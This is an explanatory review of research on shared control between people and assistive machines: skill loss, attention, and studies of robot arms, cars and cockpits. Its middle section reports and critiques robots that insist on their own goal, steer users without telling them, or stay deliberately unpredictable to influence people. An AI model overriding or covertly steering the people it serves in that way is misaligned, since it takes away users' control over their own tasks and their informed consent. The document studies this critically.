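x = B(1 − α) / (1 − A + B(1 − α))

| Assistance strength | x settles at | Final error with help on | Final error with help off | Trials to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 10 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 17 |

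Stronger help makes the assisted error smaller and the unassisted error larger. Someone who looked only at the assisted results would think the user with α = 0.8 was the best of the three.

The numbers are illustrative, but experiments support the form of the equation, which is a simplified version of the treadmill rule. In *Motor adaptation as a greedy optimization of error and effort*, Emken, Benítez Iglesias and colleagues found that an equation of this kind fitted people's errors even in conditions chosen to make it fail. They interpret it as a compromise between making errors and spending effort. The average treadmill values correspond to A = 0.76 and B of about 0.27, which would make x settle at 0.53, 0.36 and 0.18. These figures are rough too, because the walkers differed greatly in how strongly they responded to errors.

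In the model, help lowers a user's final skill only if the user forgets. If the user forgets nothing (A is exactly 1), skill x eventually reaches 1 at any level of help α below 1, and help only slows the learning. The model also predicts quick recovery. If a user whose skill has settled at 0.50 with strong help switches the help off, their skill is back to about 0.81 after 20 trials.

The model leaves out a good deal, including strategy, boredom, discouragement, and anything the user learns from seeing or feeling what the machine does. It also uses one number, A, for both the drop in effort and the forgetting of a skill, which can happen at very different speeds. On the treadmill, effort fell by a quarter in a single step, which takes about a second, while forgetting how to do something can take years.

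### Forgetting without practice

A classic experiment by Ammons and others (1958) measured that slower loss. As de Winter and colleagues describe, 300 people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointed straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off course. Half practised for one hour and half for eight. Thirty people from each half came back at each of five intervals, which were a day, a month, six months, a year and two years. Those who returned after one or two years performed worse than at the end of their training, but recovered in about 15 minutes.

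Longer breaks did more damage in other experiments too. A 2021 review of skill retention by MITRE, an American research organisation, cites a 1957 experiment by Neumann and Ammons with breaks from one minute to one year. After longer breaks, people did worse and needed more retraining.

The initial dip may come from the effects of resting and then practising without pauses, rather than from forgetting. *Long-term retention of a simple motor skill* (Ammons, 1988), a thesis by a different Ammons, reaches this conclusion from a study of 13 people who repeated a tracking task an average of 15.5 years after first learning it.

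The 1958 result is reassuring for someone who uses an assistive arm. If the software fails, a quarter of an hour of clumsy steering is a nuisance, but the old skill comes back. The result is much less reassuring for a driver, because a car that stops steering before a curve leaves only seconds to respond, which is too little time for the skill to return. De Winter and colleagues add that people forget step-by-step procedures more readily than tracking skills, so a user might still steer well but not remember what to do when the system fails.

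The experiment also differs from shared control in two ways that have opposite effects on skill. Its participants did not practise at all during the break, whereas a driver with a guided wheel still steers, which should slow the loss of skill. But the participants had all learned the task without automation, while someone who has had help from the first day has no earlier skill to recover.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

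The argument about attention goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about people supervising industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement makes both jobs difficult. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand gets out of practice, but has to take over when something unusual has happened and may need more skill than usual. People also cannot watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens. And although designers install the automation because it outperforms the operator, they expect the operator to judge whether it is working properly.

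Better automation can make the human's remaining work harder, because failures become rarer and people get less practice handling them. De Winter and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Radlmayr and others (2018) that fits this. When drivers had to take over, they left a smaller time margin before a collision if the automation had been completely reliable than if it had worked half the time. The drivers with reliable automation may have assumed that the car would handle the situation.

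However, De Winter and colleagues also cite experiments in which automated driving made people more aware of the traffic around them, provided they had a reason to stay attentive. Drivers who do not have to steer have more attention to spare, which they can give to the traffic or to something else.

Bainbridge's operators traded control with the machine, so her argument does not automatically apply to users who share it. A user who must keep steering stays active and will notice some failures through their hands or in the motion of the arm. But a user who sits back because the help is strong can become a supervisor, even if no designer planned it, and then faces the difficulties of supervision.

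### When guidance helps people learn

The main reply to this view comes from research on training with robots. Basalp, Wolf and Marchal-Crespo (2021), in *Haptic training*, reviewed 40 studies of healthy learners. Every study tested learners after training and compared them with a group that trained without guiding or disturbing forces. Methods that improved performance during training, such as forces that guide the hand, helped novices and were most useful for learning the timing of a movement. Methods that made the task harder, such as forces that push the learner further off course, were more useful for learning its path.

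A plausible reason is that a beginner does not yet know what the right movement is like. A novice who fails every attempt has plenty of errors to learn from but cannot tell what to change, and guidance can show them. A more advanced learner knows the movement and needs to refine it, and their own small errors help them do that. *Haptic feedback in violin education* notes that the benefits of guidance are less consistent in simple tasks and among people who are already proficient. *The Role of Haptic Interactions with Robots for Promoting Motor Learning* accordingly advises designers to match the training to the learner's initial skill and to the task.

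The learning model can allow for this if help changes B, the amount a user learns from each error. If a beginner without help learns so little from mistakes that B is 0.02, x settles at 0.50. If help at α = 0.5 makes the errors intelligible and raises B to 0.1, x settles at 0.71, so the beginner ends up more skilled with help than without it. In general, steady help leaves unassisted skill no worse if it multiplies B by at least 1/(1 − α), a doubling at α = 0.5 and a fivefold increase at α = 0.8. Weak help can plausibly raise B that much for a beginner, but strong help almost certainly cannot for an expert.

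The kind of force also affects learning. In *Towards functional robotic training*, healthy young people learned to handle a moving virtual object. Those who could feel the object's forces learned better. Supporting the weight of their arms made learning worse, apparently because it kept them from coordinating their movements with the object's. Abbink's case for the guided wheel relies on the driver feeling more, but a wheel that pulls toward the lane centre both informs the driver and does part of the steering.

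Steady guidance often makes little difference to learning. In *Implementation and Assessment of an Augmented Training Curriculum for Surgical Robotics* (2025), guiding forces improved trainees' performance while the forces were on, but the trainees learned no faster or slower than others. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), drivers who trained with constant guidance ended up about as skilled as drivers who taught themselves. These results count against both the claim that guidance teaches and the claim that it reliably does harm. However, they come from people who were training to improve. A person who uses a robot arm to eat lunch has no such reason to keep trying once the arm does most of the work.

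## The view that a machine should steer its user to a better strategy

Researchers who study skill and learned tools mostly take the user's goal as given and study how well the user pursues it. But a user can competently pursue the wrong goal. Someone with a joystick may guide a robot arm to a grip that will not hold, or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. Software that infers the user's goal and helps them reach it will help them make these mistakes. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) therefore reject the usual assumption that the user is always right about the goal. They argue that if the software has identified a better goal, the robot should try to get the user to adopt it.

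On this view, changing the user's strategy is a way to get the task done. Its proponents want the robot to insist on the better strategy when the user is willing to change and to comply when the user is not, which they call mutual adaptation. They do not want it to overrule everyone, because people who cannot get their way may lose trust in the robot and stop using it.

The view is most plausible when the machine has information that the user lacks. For example, the arm's software may have located one bottle less precisely than another. Similarly, a person and a robot might carry a table through a door. The robot should walk facing the door because its sensor faces forward, but a new user has no way of knowing that and may turn the table the other way.

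### Deciding when to insist

Nikolaidis and colleagues' software works with a short list of goals, such as the left and right bottles on a table, and its designers specify how good each one is. It models the user as pursuing one goal at a time and judging where the robot is heading from only its last few moves. The model limits the user's memory this way because people often lack the time to weigh everything that has happened. In the bottle task, the researchers set the memory to a single move.

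In the model, a user who sees the robot heading for a different goal switches to that goal with probability a, and otherwise stays with their own. The number a is the user's adaptability. (The paper writes it as α, the letter used above for assistance strength.) A forward move could lead to either bottle, so the user may be unsure what the robot is doing. For a user who wants the left bottle, the probability of switching is therefore

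P(switch to right) = a × P(robot is heading right | its last move)

where the second factor is the user's own estimate. The software can observe neither a nor the user's goal. It keeps a probability for every combination of the two, with a limited to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and revises these after each push on the joystick:

P(a, goal now) ∝ P(push | goal now) × Σ P(goal now | earlier goal, a, robot's move) × P(a, earlier goal)

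The sum runs over the goals the user may have had a moment earlier. The formula is Bayes' rule, as in ordinary goal inference, with an extra factor that lets the goal change in response to the robot. When the robot moves right, low values of a become more probable if the user keeps pushing left, and high values become more probable if the user starts pushing right.

The last part of the method is a penalty for disagreement. When two partners turn a table in opposite directions, it doesn't move, so a robot gains nothing by opposing a stubborn partner. A joystick, however, moves the arm only if the software lets it. Software designed only to complete the task would move the arm to the better bottle regardless of the user's input. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract points for every step in which the robot seems to pursue a different goal from the user's, and the software chooses actions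 with the highest expected total score. In policy blending terms, α switches between 0 and 1, because the arm follows the joystick when the software estimates with high confidence that user and robot share a goal, and follows the plan otherwise.

A simplified example shows how the penalty works. Suppose the better goal pays 10 points, the user's goal pays 6, and each step of disagreement costs 1, for up to 8 steps. If the robot insists, there is always a first step of disagreement. A second follows with probability 1 − a, a third with probability (1 − a)², and so on. The expected payoff of insisting is

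10 − [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)⁷] = 10 − (1 − (1 − a)⁸) / a

| Adaptability a | Expected steps of disagreement | Payoff if the robot insists | Payoff if it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6 |

The robot overrules the pliable user and complies with the stubborn one, and the dividing line is at a ≈ 0.21.

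A robot can estimate a by insisting on its strategy and observing whether the user switches. Suppose a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. If the user refuses to switch once, the probability that a is 0.5 falls to 0.34, and after a second refusal it falls to 0.22. If changing course carries no penalty, the best plan is to insist for one step and comply if the user refuses. This plan yields 6.1 points on average, compared with 6 for complying at once and 5.6 for insisting to the end.

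The calculation accounts for the user's wishes only through the penalty. Once the user switches, the penalty stops, and the software scores the outcome as if the user had wanted the other goal all along. It treats a user who gives up something they cared about the same as one who had no strong preference.

### Bottles, tables and corridors

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method with 51 people who used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles off a table. Each person first said which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the experimenters then defined the other one as better. Taking the better bottle first earned 11 points, taking the user's choice first earned 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted 0.32, so about three steps of disagreement cancelled out the gain. Everyone did the task three times.

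For 17 people, the robot always helped with the bottle it inferred they wanted. Fifteen of them took their own choice every time. For 16 others, the robot used the new method. Twelve of these took the robot's bottle at least once. Nine did so in the last trial, so three had switched and gone back. For the remaining 18, the robot always went to the "better" bottle whatever they did.

The group with the new method scored significantly higher than the group whose robot complied. Their average trust in the robot was 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than among people whose robot ignored them. Their trust did not differ significantly from trust in the compliant robot, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The experimenters had warned only the first two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own", so surprise may explain part of the low trust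 in the robot that ignored its users.

The experiment shows that a robot can change what people aim for simply by moving the other way. It does not show that the participants were better off, because the second bottle was better only in the experimenters' scoring. They lost little by taking it, and they could not judge whether the robot was right.

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) reports online experiments with the table-carrying task, in which people clicked buttons and watched videos of the robot. A pilot with 30 people used a memory of one move. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching to each other's plan at the same time. When the person went back to their original plan, the software wrongly counted this as willingness to follow the robot. A memory of three moves worked better. In the main experiment, 57% of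 people adopted the robot's plan, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them.

People who initially trusted the robot more, or were less confident in their own ability, were more likely to give way to it. In a test of repeated trials with 43 people, everyone who gave way in the first half did so again in the second. But the robot also started pushing again in the second half, so this does not show that they had adopted its plan. A test without the robot pushing would have shown whether they had. Of those who held out in the first half, only 13% gave way in the second, even though their trust in the robot had grown.

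Another 58 people carried the table with the robot and then had to pass it in a corridor, where it always started on the side that conflicted with their choice. Of those who had refused to give way when carrying the table, 79% refused again in the corridor. One explained that the robot had given way before, "so I stood my ground". Of those who had given way when carrying the table, only half gave way in the corridor.

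The model treats a user's adaptability as a fixed trait during a task. These results suggest that it also depends on what the user has learned about the robot. A robot that complies with stubborn users teaches them that being stubborn works, so they will be harder to steer next time, including when the robot is right.

### People who keep adapting

Roboticists have developed several kinds of algorithm for influencing people. A common kind, according to *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), models what the person wants and plans robot actions that lead them to behave as desired. Others infer a person's strategy from repeated encounters, or learn from recorded interactions which actions influence people. The paper's method steers people into situations where their actions reveal their goal. That could help shared control. For instance,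 an arm could move to a point where the user would have to push one way for the bottle and another for the cup.

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier algorithms fail over time because they assume people will always react to the robot in the same way. Under their narrow technical definition, a robot's behaviour is influential if it gives the robot a higher expected total reward than its original behaviour would, and if the person acts on a different policy in response. The person doesn't have to benefit, so a car that increases its reward by frightening a driver into braking counts as influencing the driver. An arm that makes its user careless without increasing its reward does not count.

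Their model of the person has three levels:

- action = π(situation, z)
- next z = g(situation, both agents' actions, z, φ)
- next φ = h(situation, both agents' actions, φ)

Here z is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and φ is the set of rules by which they change strategy. A driver may at first follow the rule "if that car cuts in, slow down". After the car has cut in several times, the rule may become "if that car cuts in, speed up and block it". Earlier algorithms let z change but keep φ fixed. The bounded-memory model similarly lets the user's goal change but keeps the value of a fixed.

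In a preliminary study, 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each met an automated car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's software earned points for slowing the person down and lost points for collisions. It planned each encounter as a game in which the car moves first and the driver makes the best reply. Online participants chose whether to yield or pass, and passed more often at the end than at the start. Simulator participants got significantly further along the road in their last encounters than in their first. They had practised without the automated car until they drove expertly, so general driving practice is unlikely to explain the change.

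Sagheb and colleagues then tested two methods that allow for such changes. In the first test, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone flew across their path. Each person met two versions of the drone 25 times. One planned like the car in the preliminary study. The other earned extra reward for keeping the person uncertain about its aims:

reward = task reward + λ × uncertainty about the drone's aims

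where λ sets how much uncertainty is worth. In practice, this drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. It spent significantly less time backing away from people. The ordinary drone backed away more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so this study is weak evidence that the older method wore off.

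In the second test, 20 people drove in a simulator and met an automated car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection with each of three methods. The full version of the new method slowed them down more than the older method did, whether or not the older method added random noise to the car's movements, so noise alone was evidently not enough to keep the car unpredictable. Participants found the car using the new method harder to predict and said they changed their own driving more. Sagheb and colleagues observed that drivers learned to get around the other two cars, but the reported comparisons use averages over all encounters and so do not directly measure how fast the effect faded.

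Keeping people uncertain lowers their trust. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 paper, 30 people in a simulator met a merging car 20 times under each of three methods. When the car was predictable and accommodating, drivers increasingly refused to let it in. When it was unpredictable, they gave way, but their median trust fell from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale. A third version was predictable until drivers began to take advantage of it, then became unpredictable. It slowed drivers about as much as the unpredictable car and had a median trust of 3.

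Mun and colleagues also report that a simulated driver took advantage of a predictable car even when the car was assertive. They conclude that a robot loses its influence by being predictable. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when certain, so the result follows largely from that design.

Most of this work concerns robots that act beside people. A driver controls their own car and can overtake the automated one, whose objective may differ from theirs. In the driving studies, the automated car's objective favoured slowing people down, whether or not they were driving too fast. Someone who shares control of a robot arm with software wants the arm to do their task and has no other arm to use. They may still learn to work around its steering over months, much as the drivers did, and the corridor experiment suggests that people can learn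 this quickly. Varying the arm's behaviour to keep it unpredictable would be a poor remedy, because it would make the arm harder to learn to use.

### When the robot is wrong

The case for steering depends on the robot having the better goal, and every experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that it did. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines that assumption mathematically. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers from the orders what the person wants and does whatever seems best for achieving it. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot has a correct model of the person, the second robot does at least as well on average and usually better. Its eventual advantage is larger when the person errs more often, but it also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

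This supports disobeying some orders, but Milli and colleagues' robot disobeys to give people what they already want, not to change their goal. The result also depends on the robot having the right model of what people want. In simulations where the model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed.

For example, a user may want the left bottle first because it contains their medicine. Software that compares only the bottles' weight and the reliability of the grip may rate the right-hand bottle as better and push the user toward it. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey the first several orders and record how often it would have chosen the same action using each order alone as evidence of what the user wants. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, and it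 should keep obeying. They advise designers to err on the side of obedience until the models are better.

The bounded-memory method has no such check. It estimates whether the user will give way, not whether the user is mistaken. Trusting people and people with little confidence in themselves give way more readily, and presumably they would also do so for a robot with a worse goal. A fair test would make the robot right in some trials and wrong in others, and see whether people can tell the difference. They may not always be able to. A later paper, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), cites an experiment in which people followed an emergency guide robot during a simulated fire alarm, though half of them had seen it guide badly minutes before.

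That paper also addresses a second objection, that the robot steers people without telling them. In the table-clearing study, people knew that the robot might ignore their inputs, but not that it was testing how easily they would give in. *Responsible Personalisation* makes the related point that designers can build manipulation into a system by making users' compliance an objective.

A robot can also steer its user by speaking. In the later experiment, 151 people did the table-carrying task online with one of three robots. When the robot only turned the table its own way, 60% of users adopted its plan. When it could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did, though the difference was not statistically significant. When it could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", all of them did, and they trusted it about as much as the other users trusted the silent robot.

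When the robot claimed to know best, the researchers could not show that people trusted it as much as they trusted the silent robot. Several people did not believe the claim, and one commented that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up, the robot dropped the words "I think" from its claim, and 90% of people gave way, but people remained sceptical.

An open request at least tells the user what the robot is steering them toward, but full compliance with an unexplained request is not informed agreement, because the participants had no way to check whether the robot was right. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead explain that its forward camera cannot see the door, though they did not test this. A user could check that explanation, and could still refuse if they had a reason the software's model left out.

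## Whether assisted drivers and pilots lose skill and attention

Most experiments with assisted robot arms last about an hour, but airline pilots have spent whole careers with automation, and many drivers can now use it on every trip. Researchers have tested whether these pilots and drivers get worse at steering without the help, pay less attention when they have it, or take more risks. Much of the automation they studied trades control rather than sharing it, meaning that the person can let go and supervise while the machine does the work. The findings therefore apply most directly to people who use assistance this way.

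### Driving again without lane keeping

The most direct test of skill is a withdrawal test, which takes the assistance away and compares people's performance with their own earlier baseline. Miller ran one in a driving simulator for the dissertation *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems* (2018). Forty-eight people from the Seattle area each made eight drives of about 20 minutes on three days within a week, following another car along a two-lane country road.

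Thirty of the 48 drivers had lane keeping, which held the car in the centre of the lane, for the third to sixth drives, or about 80 minutes. They could override it or leave the wheel alone, and they controlled the speed throughout. The other 18 steered by hand in all eight drives. From the second drive to the seventh, everyone also did tasks on a touchscreen, such as choosing a song or dialling a number.

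Miller measured each car's side-to-side wandering as the standard deviation of its position in the lane. The table shows estimates from Miller's statistical model, converted to inches, for a woman aged 25 to 34 on a straight road.

| Drive | Lane-keeping group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no touchscreen tasks) | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 (with tasks) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 7 (with tasks, lane keeping now off) | 13.0 | 9.7 |
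| 8 (no tasks, lane keeping still off) | 8.2 | 7.4 |

Between the second drive and the seventh, wandering grew by about 16% in the lane-keeping group and shrank by about 9% in the manual group. In the last drive, the lane-keeping group wandered only about 4% more than in their first, while the manual group wandered 13% less. Some of the final gap therefore comes from practice that the lane-keeping group missed.

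The increase in the seventh drive may come mostly from longer glances away from the road, not from worse steering. Drivers who had used lane keeping looked at the touchscreen for an average of 1.90 seconds at a time, up from 1.54 seconds before they had it, while the manual group's average stayed at 1.50 seconds. Someone who looks away for longer will drift further even if they steer as well as ever. With lane keeping on, drivers could take long glances safely, and they seem to have kept the habit after it became dangerous.

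The last drive, which had no touchscreen tasks, is a better test of steering alone. After adjusting for the groups' starting points, the lane-keeping drivers wandered about 20% more than the manual drivers, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). But by then they had steered by hand for another 20 minutes, and people recover the skill quickly even after a long break. The gap may have been smaller because the drivers had nothing to look at but the road, or because they had already relearned some of what they had lost. Miller could have told these explanations apart by having half the drivers do the last two drives in the opposite order.

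Drivers who reported more trust in the lane-keeping assistance had the largest decline in driving performance when it was gone. They also had riskier driving habits in general, so trust may not have caused the decline.

### Airline pilots flying by hand

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make.) None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

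The pilots could still handle the aircraft. When they flew arrivals and approaches by hand, they did not stray from their assigned course, speed or altitude significantly more often than on autopilot. They had more trouble when they broke off a landing and climbed away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two manual conditions.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the flight computer, nearly all could tune in a radio beacon and fly to it, but only one completed the route without a significant error. Seven were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where to break off the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

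Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail without warning. When the airspeed readings became false, every pilot said something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times. Mengelkoch and others found a similar split between handling and thinking in a 1971 experiment. After four months without flying, pilots had lost more of their procedural skill than of their skill at handling the controls.

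About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' minds wandered 20% of the time with the autopilot on, but only 7% of the time when they flew without any of the aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills as long as they follow what the automation is doing.

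The evidence for this is weak. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began to use automation, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without it. Pilots whose minds wander easily might make more errors however much they had used automation. Pilots who had practised instrument failures in training also did no better than the rest, so the failures may have been hard for anyone.

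Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes flew by hand while following the flight director. Casner and colleagues judged that this probably does not keep their instrument reading sharp, because the flight director calculates which way to move the controls. Similarly, a driver whose steering wheel pulls toward the lane centre could keep moving the wheel yet get out of practice at judging the road, in which case keeping the driver's hands busy would protect only part of the skill.

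For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots kept to the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice was a better predictor of accuracy than total experience or time since flight school.

This result and the finding that handling skills survive can both be true, because the two teams measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as a speed more than 10 knots off, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged deviations of every size. A pilot can therefore become less precise without making an error large enough for Casner and colleagues to count.

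Unlike short-haul pilots, long-haul pilots use automation intensively and make only a few flights a month. Haslbeck and Hoermann blame automation in their subtitle, but a pilot who seldom lands would get rusty even without it.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which thirty airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline transport licence. That standard is a rough baseline because many of the pilots had presumably met it once. They had probably lost some skill, but the result does not separate the effect of automation from that of infrequent practice. The pilots still believed they were highly skilled.

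### Distraction during a month with Pilot Assist

Loss of attention can be dangerous even if skill is intact, because a driver looking at a phone cannot use their skill. For *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed 29 Boston-area drivers who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks.

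The car had adaptive cruise control and a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist, which also steered. Drivers could choose whether to use the system, but were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts marked every second of video in which the driver was handling a phone, eating, grooming or doing something else that occupied both eyes and hands. They counted only driving on motorways and similar roads.

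Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so Reagan and colleagues divided the drivers into three groups. The ten people in group A drove before the first update, the ten in group B between the updates, and the nine in group C after both.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time distracted, manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Time distracted, manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
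| Time distracted, Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Time distracted, Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled over the month. These drivers were cautious at first and were distracted less with the system on than with it off, but by the end of the month they were distracted more with it on. Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning, and that hardly changed.

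Some of these figures come from very little driving, as the last two rows of the table show. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes in the second half of the month and were distracted for about nine of those minutes. Nearly all of that distraction was eating, grooming and similar activities, while their use of electronics went down. One driver eating breakfast could account for much of the change. Group B's increase was statistically significant and group A's was not, but neither is firm evidence of how fast people in general adapt.

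Group C may also have adapted, but sooner. Its members averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with about ten minutes in group A. If distraction grows with hours of use, group C could have gone through the whole change in the first few days, and a two-week average would hide it. Plotting distraction against hours of use, starting from each person's first trip, would help show whether this happened.

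But group C also differed in other ways. Reagan and colleagues had changed their recruitment to get people who drove a lot on motorways. The training for this group stressed the system's benefits, whereas the first two groups had heard more about its limits. The steering also cut out less often after the first software update. Any of these differences could have made drivers complacent from the start.

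The study also lacked a group that drove the same cars for a month without automation. In groups A and C, distraction rose significantly during manual driving as well. The drivers may have got used to the car and forgotten the cameras, or a habit they formed with Pilot Assist may have spread to manual driving, as long glances did in Miller's study.

The ten Volvo drivers in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) are the people in group A, so the article isn't separate evidence. In a correction to it, IIHS said the drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. The 2024 paper gives nearly the same number, 17.4, for Pilot Assist compared with manual driving in the last two weeks. The drivers' odds of taking both hands off with Pilot Assist in that period were 9.55 times as high as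 in their first two weeks with it. IIHS seems to have attached the larger number to the wrong comparison.

These drivers had both hands off the wheel for only 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month, up from 0.5%. Group B almost never let go, and group C's small increase was not statistically significant.

### Learning when Autopilot will complain

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises a second study by IIHS and MIT. The study followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot, the car's Level 2 system.

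Autopilot monitored the driver's attention only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car displayed a reminder that the driver could dismiss by nudging the wheel. If the driver did nothing, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Roughly half the time, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts.

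Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to let the reminder come and then dismiss it quickly. In the ten seconds before and after a reminder, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after the reminder stopped.

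The drivers learned what the sensor responded to and provided it, which fits the view that people learn to use an assisted machine as they would a tool. The same few weeks of learning that made them better at operating Autopilot also made them rely on it more and supervise it less well.

This study is better evidence of change over time than the Volvo study because its drivers had never used such a system and changed week by week. Its main weakness is that the attention results cover only the moments around a reminder, when a driver is likely to have been inactive already, so they do not show how much of all driving time was distracted. It had no comparison group either.

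### Driving faster with steering guidance

People may also use the safety a machine gives them to go faster. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) tested this with haptic shared control of the steering in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* Although de Winter and Abbink later took opposite sides in the debate about sharing the wheel, they both accept this experiment.

Twenty-four people drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a lane 2.2 metres wide with cones on both sides. The experimenters asked them to drive as they normally would while hitting as few cones as possible, and gave no advice about speed. Everyone drove the 13.9 km route four times, in varying order, after practising for about six minutes with each kind of guidance.

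| Guidance | Average speed | Time above 125 km/h | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105.7 km/h | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Continuous | 113.3 km/h | 23.8% | 3.4% |
| Continuous, fading out at 125–130 km/h | 106.4 km/h | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Only when the car was about to stray | 108.3 km/h | 13.4% | 3.9% |

People drove 7.6 km/h faster on average with continuous guidance than without it (113.3 versus 105.7 km/h). They still spent less than half as much time outside the lane, and they had longer before they would cross its edge. Driving faster therefore cancelled only part of the safety the guidance added, at least while nothing went wrong. A crash would be worse, because a car has about 15% more kinetic energy at the higher speed.

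The fading guidance was identical to the continuous kind up to 125 km/h, then its force fell linearly to zero at 130 km/h. With it, people drove about as fast as they did with no guidance, even though 14 of the 24 never reached 125 km/h. The drivers had felt the force disappear during practice, and knowing that it would do so again was apparently enough to slow them down. The increase in speed with continuous guidance therefore depended on what drivers expected the machine to do, and was not an automatic reaction to the feel of the wheel.

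Melman and colleagues measured driving during a single session with each kind of guidance and did not test whether the faster driving would grow over months or continue without the guidance. Miller's experiment hints that such changes can outlast the help. Drivers with lane keeping left a smaller time margin before a collision with the car ahead, although the system did not control speed. In the first drive after the system was removed, their margin was still about a third smaller than the manual group's, after adjusting for the groups' starting differences. By the last drive, the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

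### A deer and a barrel

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) reports more hopeful results. In the study, 48 people each drove a simulator four times over about two weeks. A quarter had lane keeping, which vibrated the seat when the car neared the edge of the lane and steered the car back if it crossed the line. A quarter had an advanced form of adaptive cruise control, a quarter had both systems, and the rest had neither.

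In the first and last sessions, either a deer ran across the road or a barrel rolled off a truck. The researchers reasoned that people should crash more often in the last session than in the first if they become worse drivers as they adapt to assistance, and less often if they have trouble only because they do not yet understand the system.

| Group (12 people each) | Crashed in session 1 | Crashed in session 4 |
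|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 11 | 9 |
| Lane keeping | 9 | 11 |
| Cruise control | 11 | 9 |
| Both | 12 | 8 |

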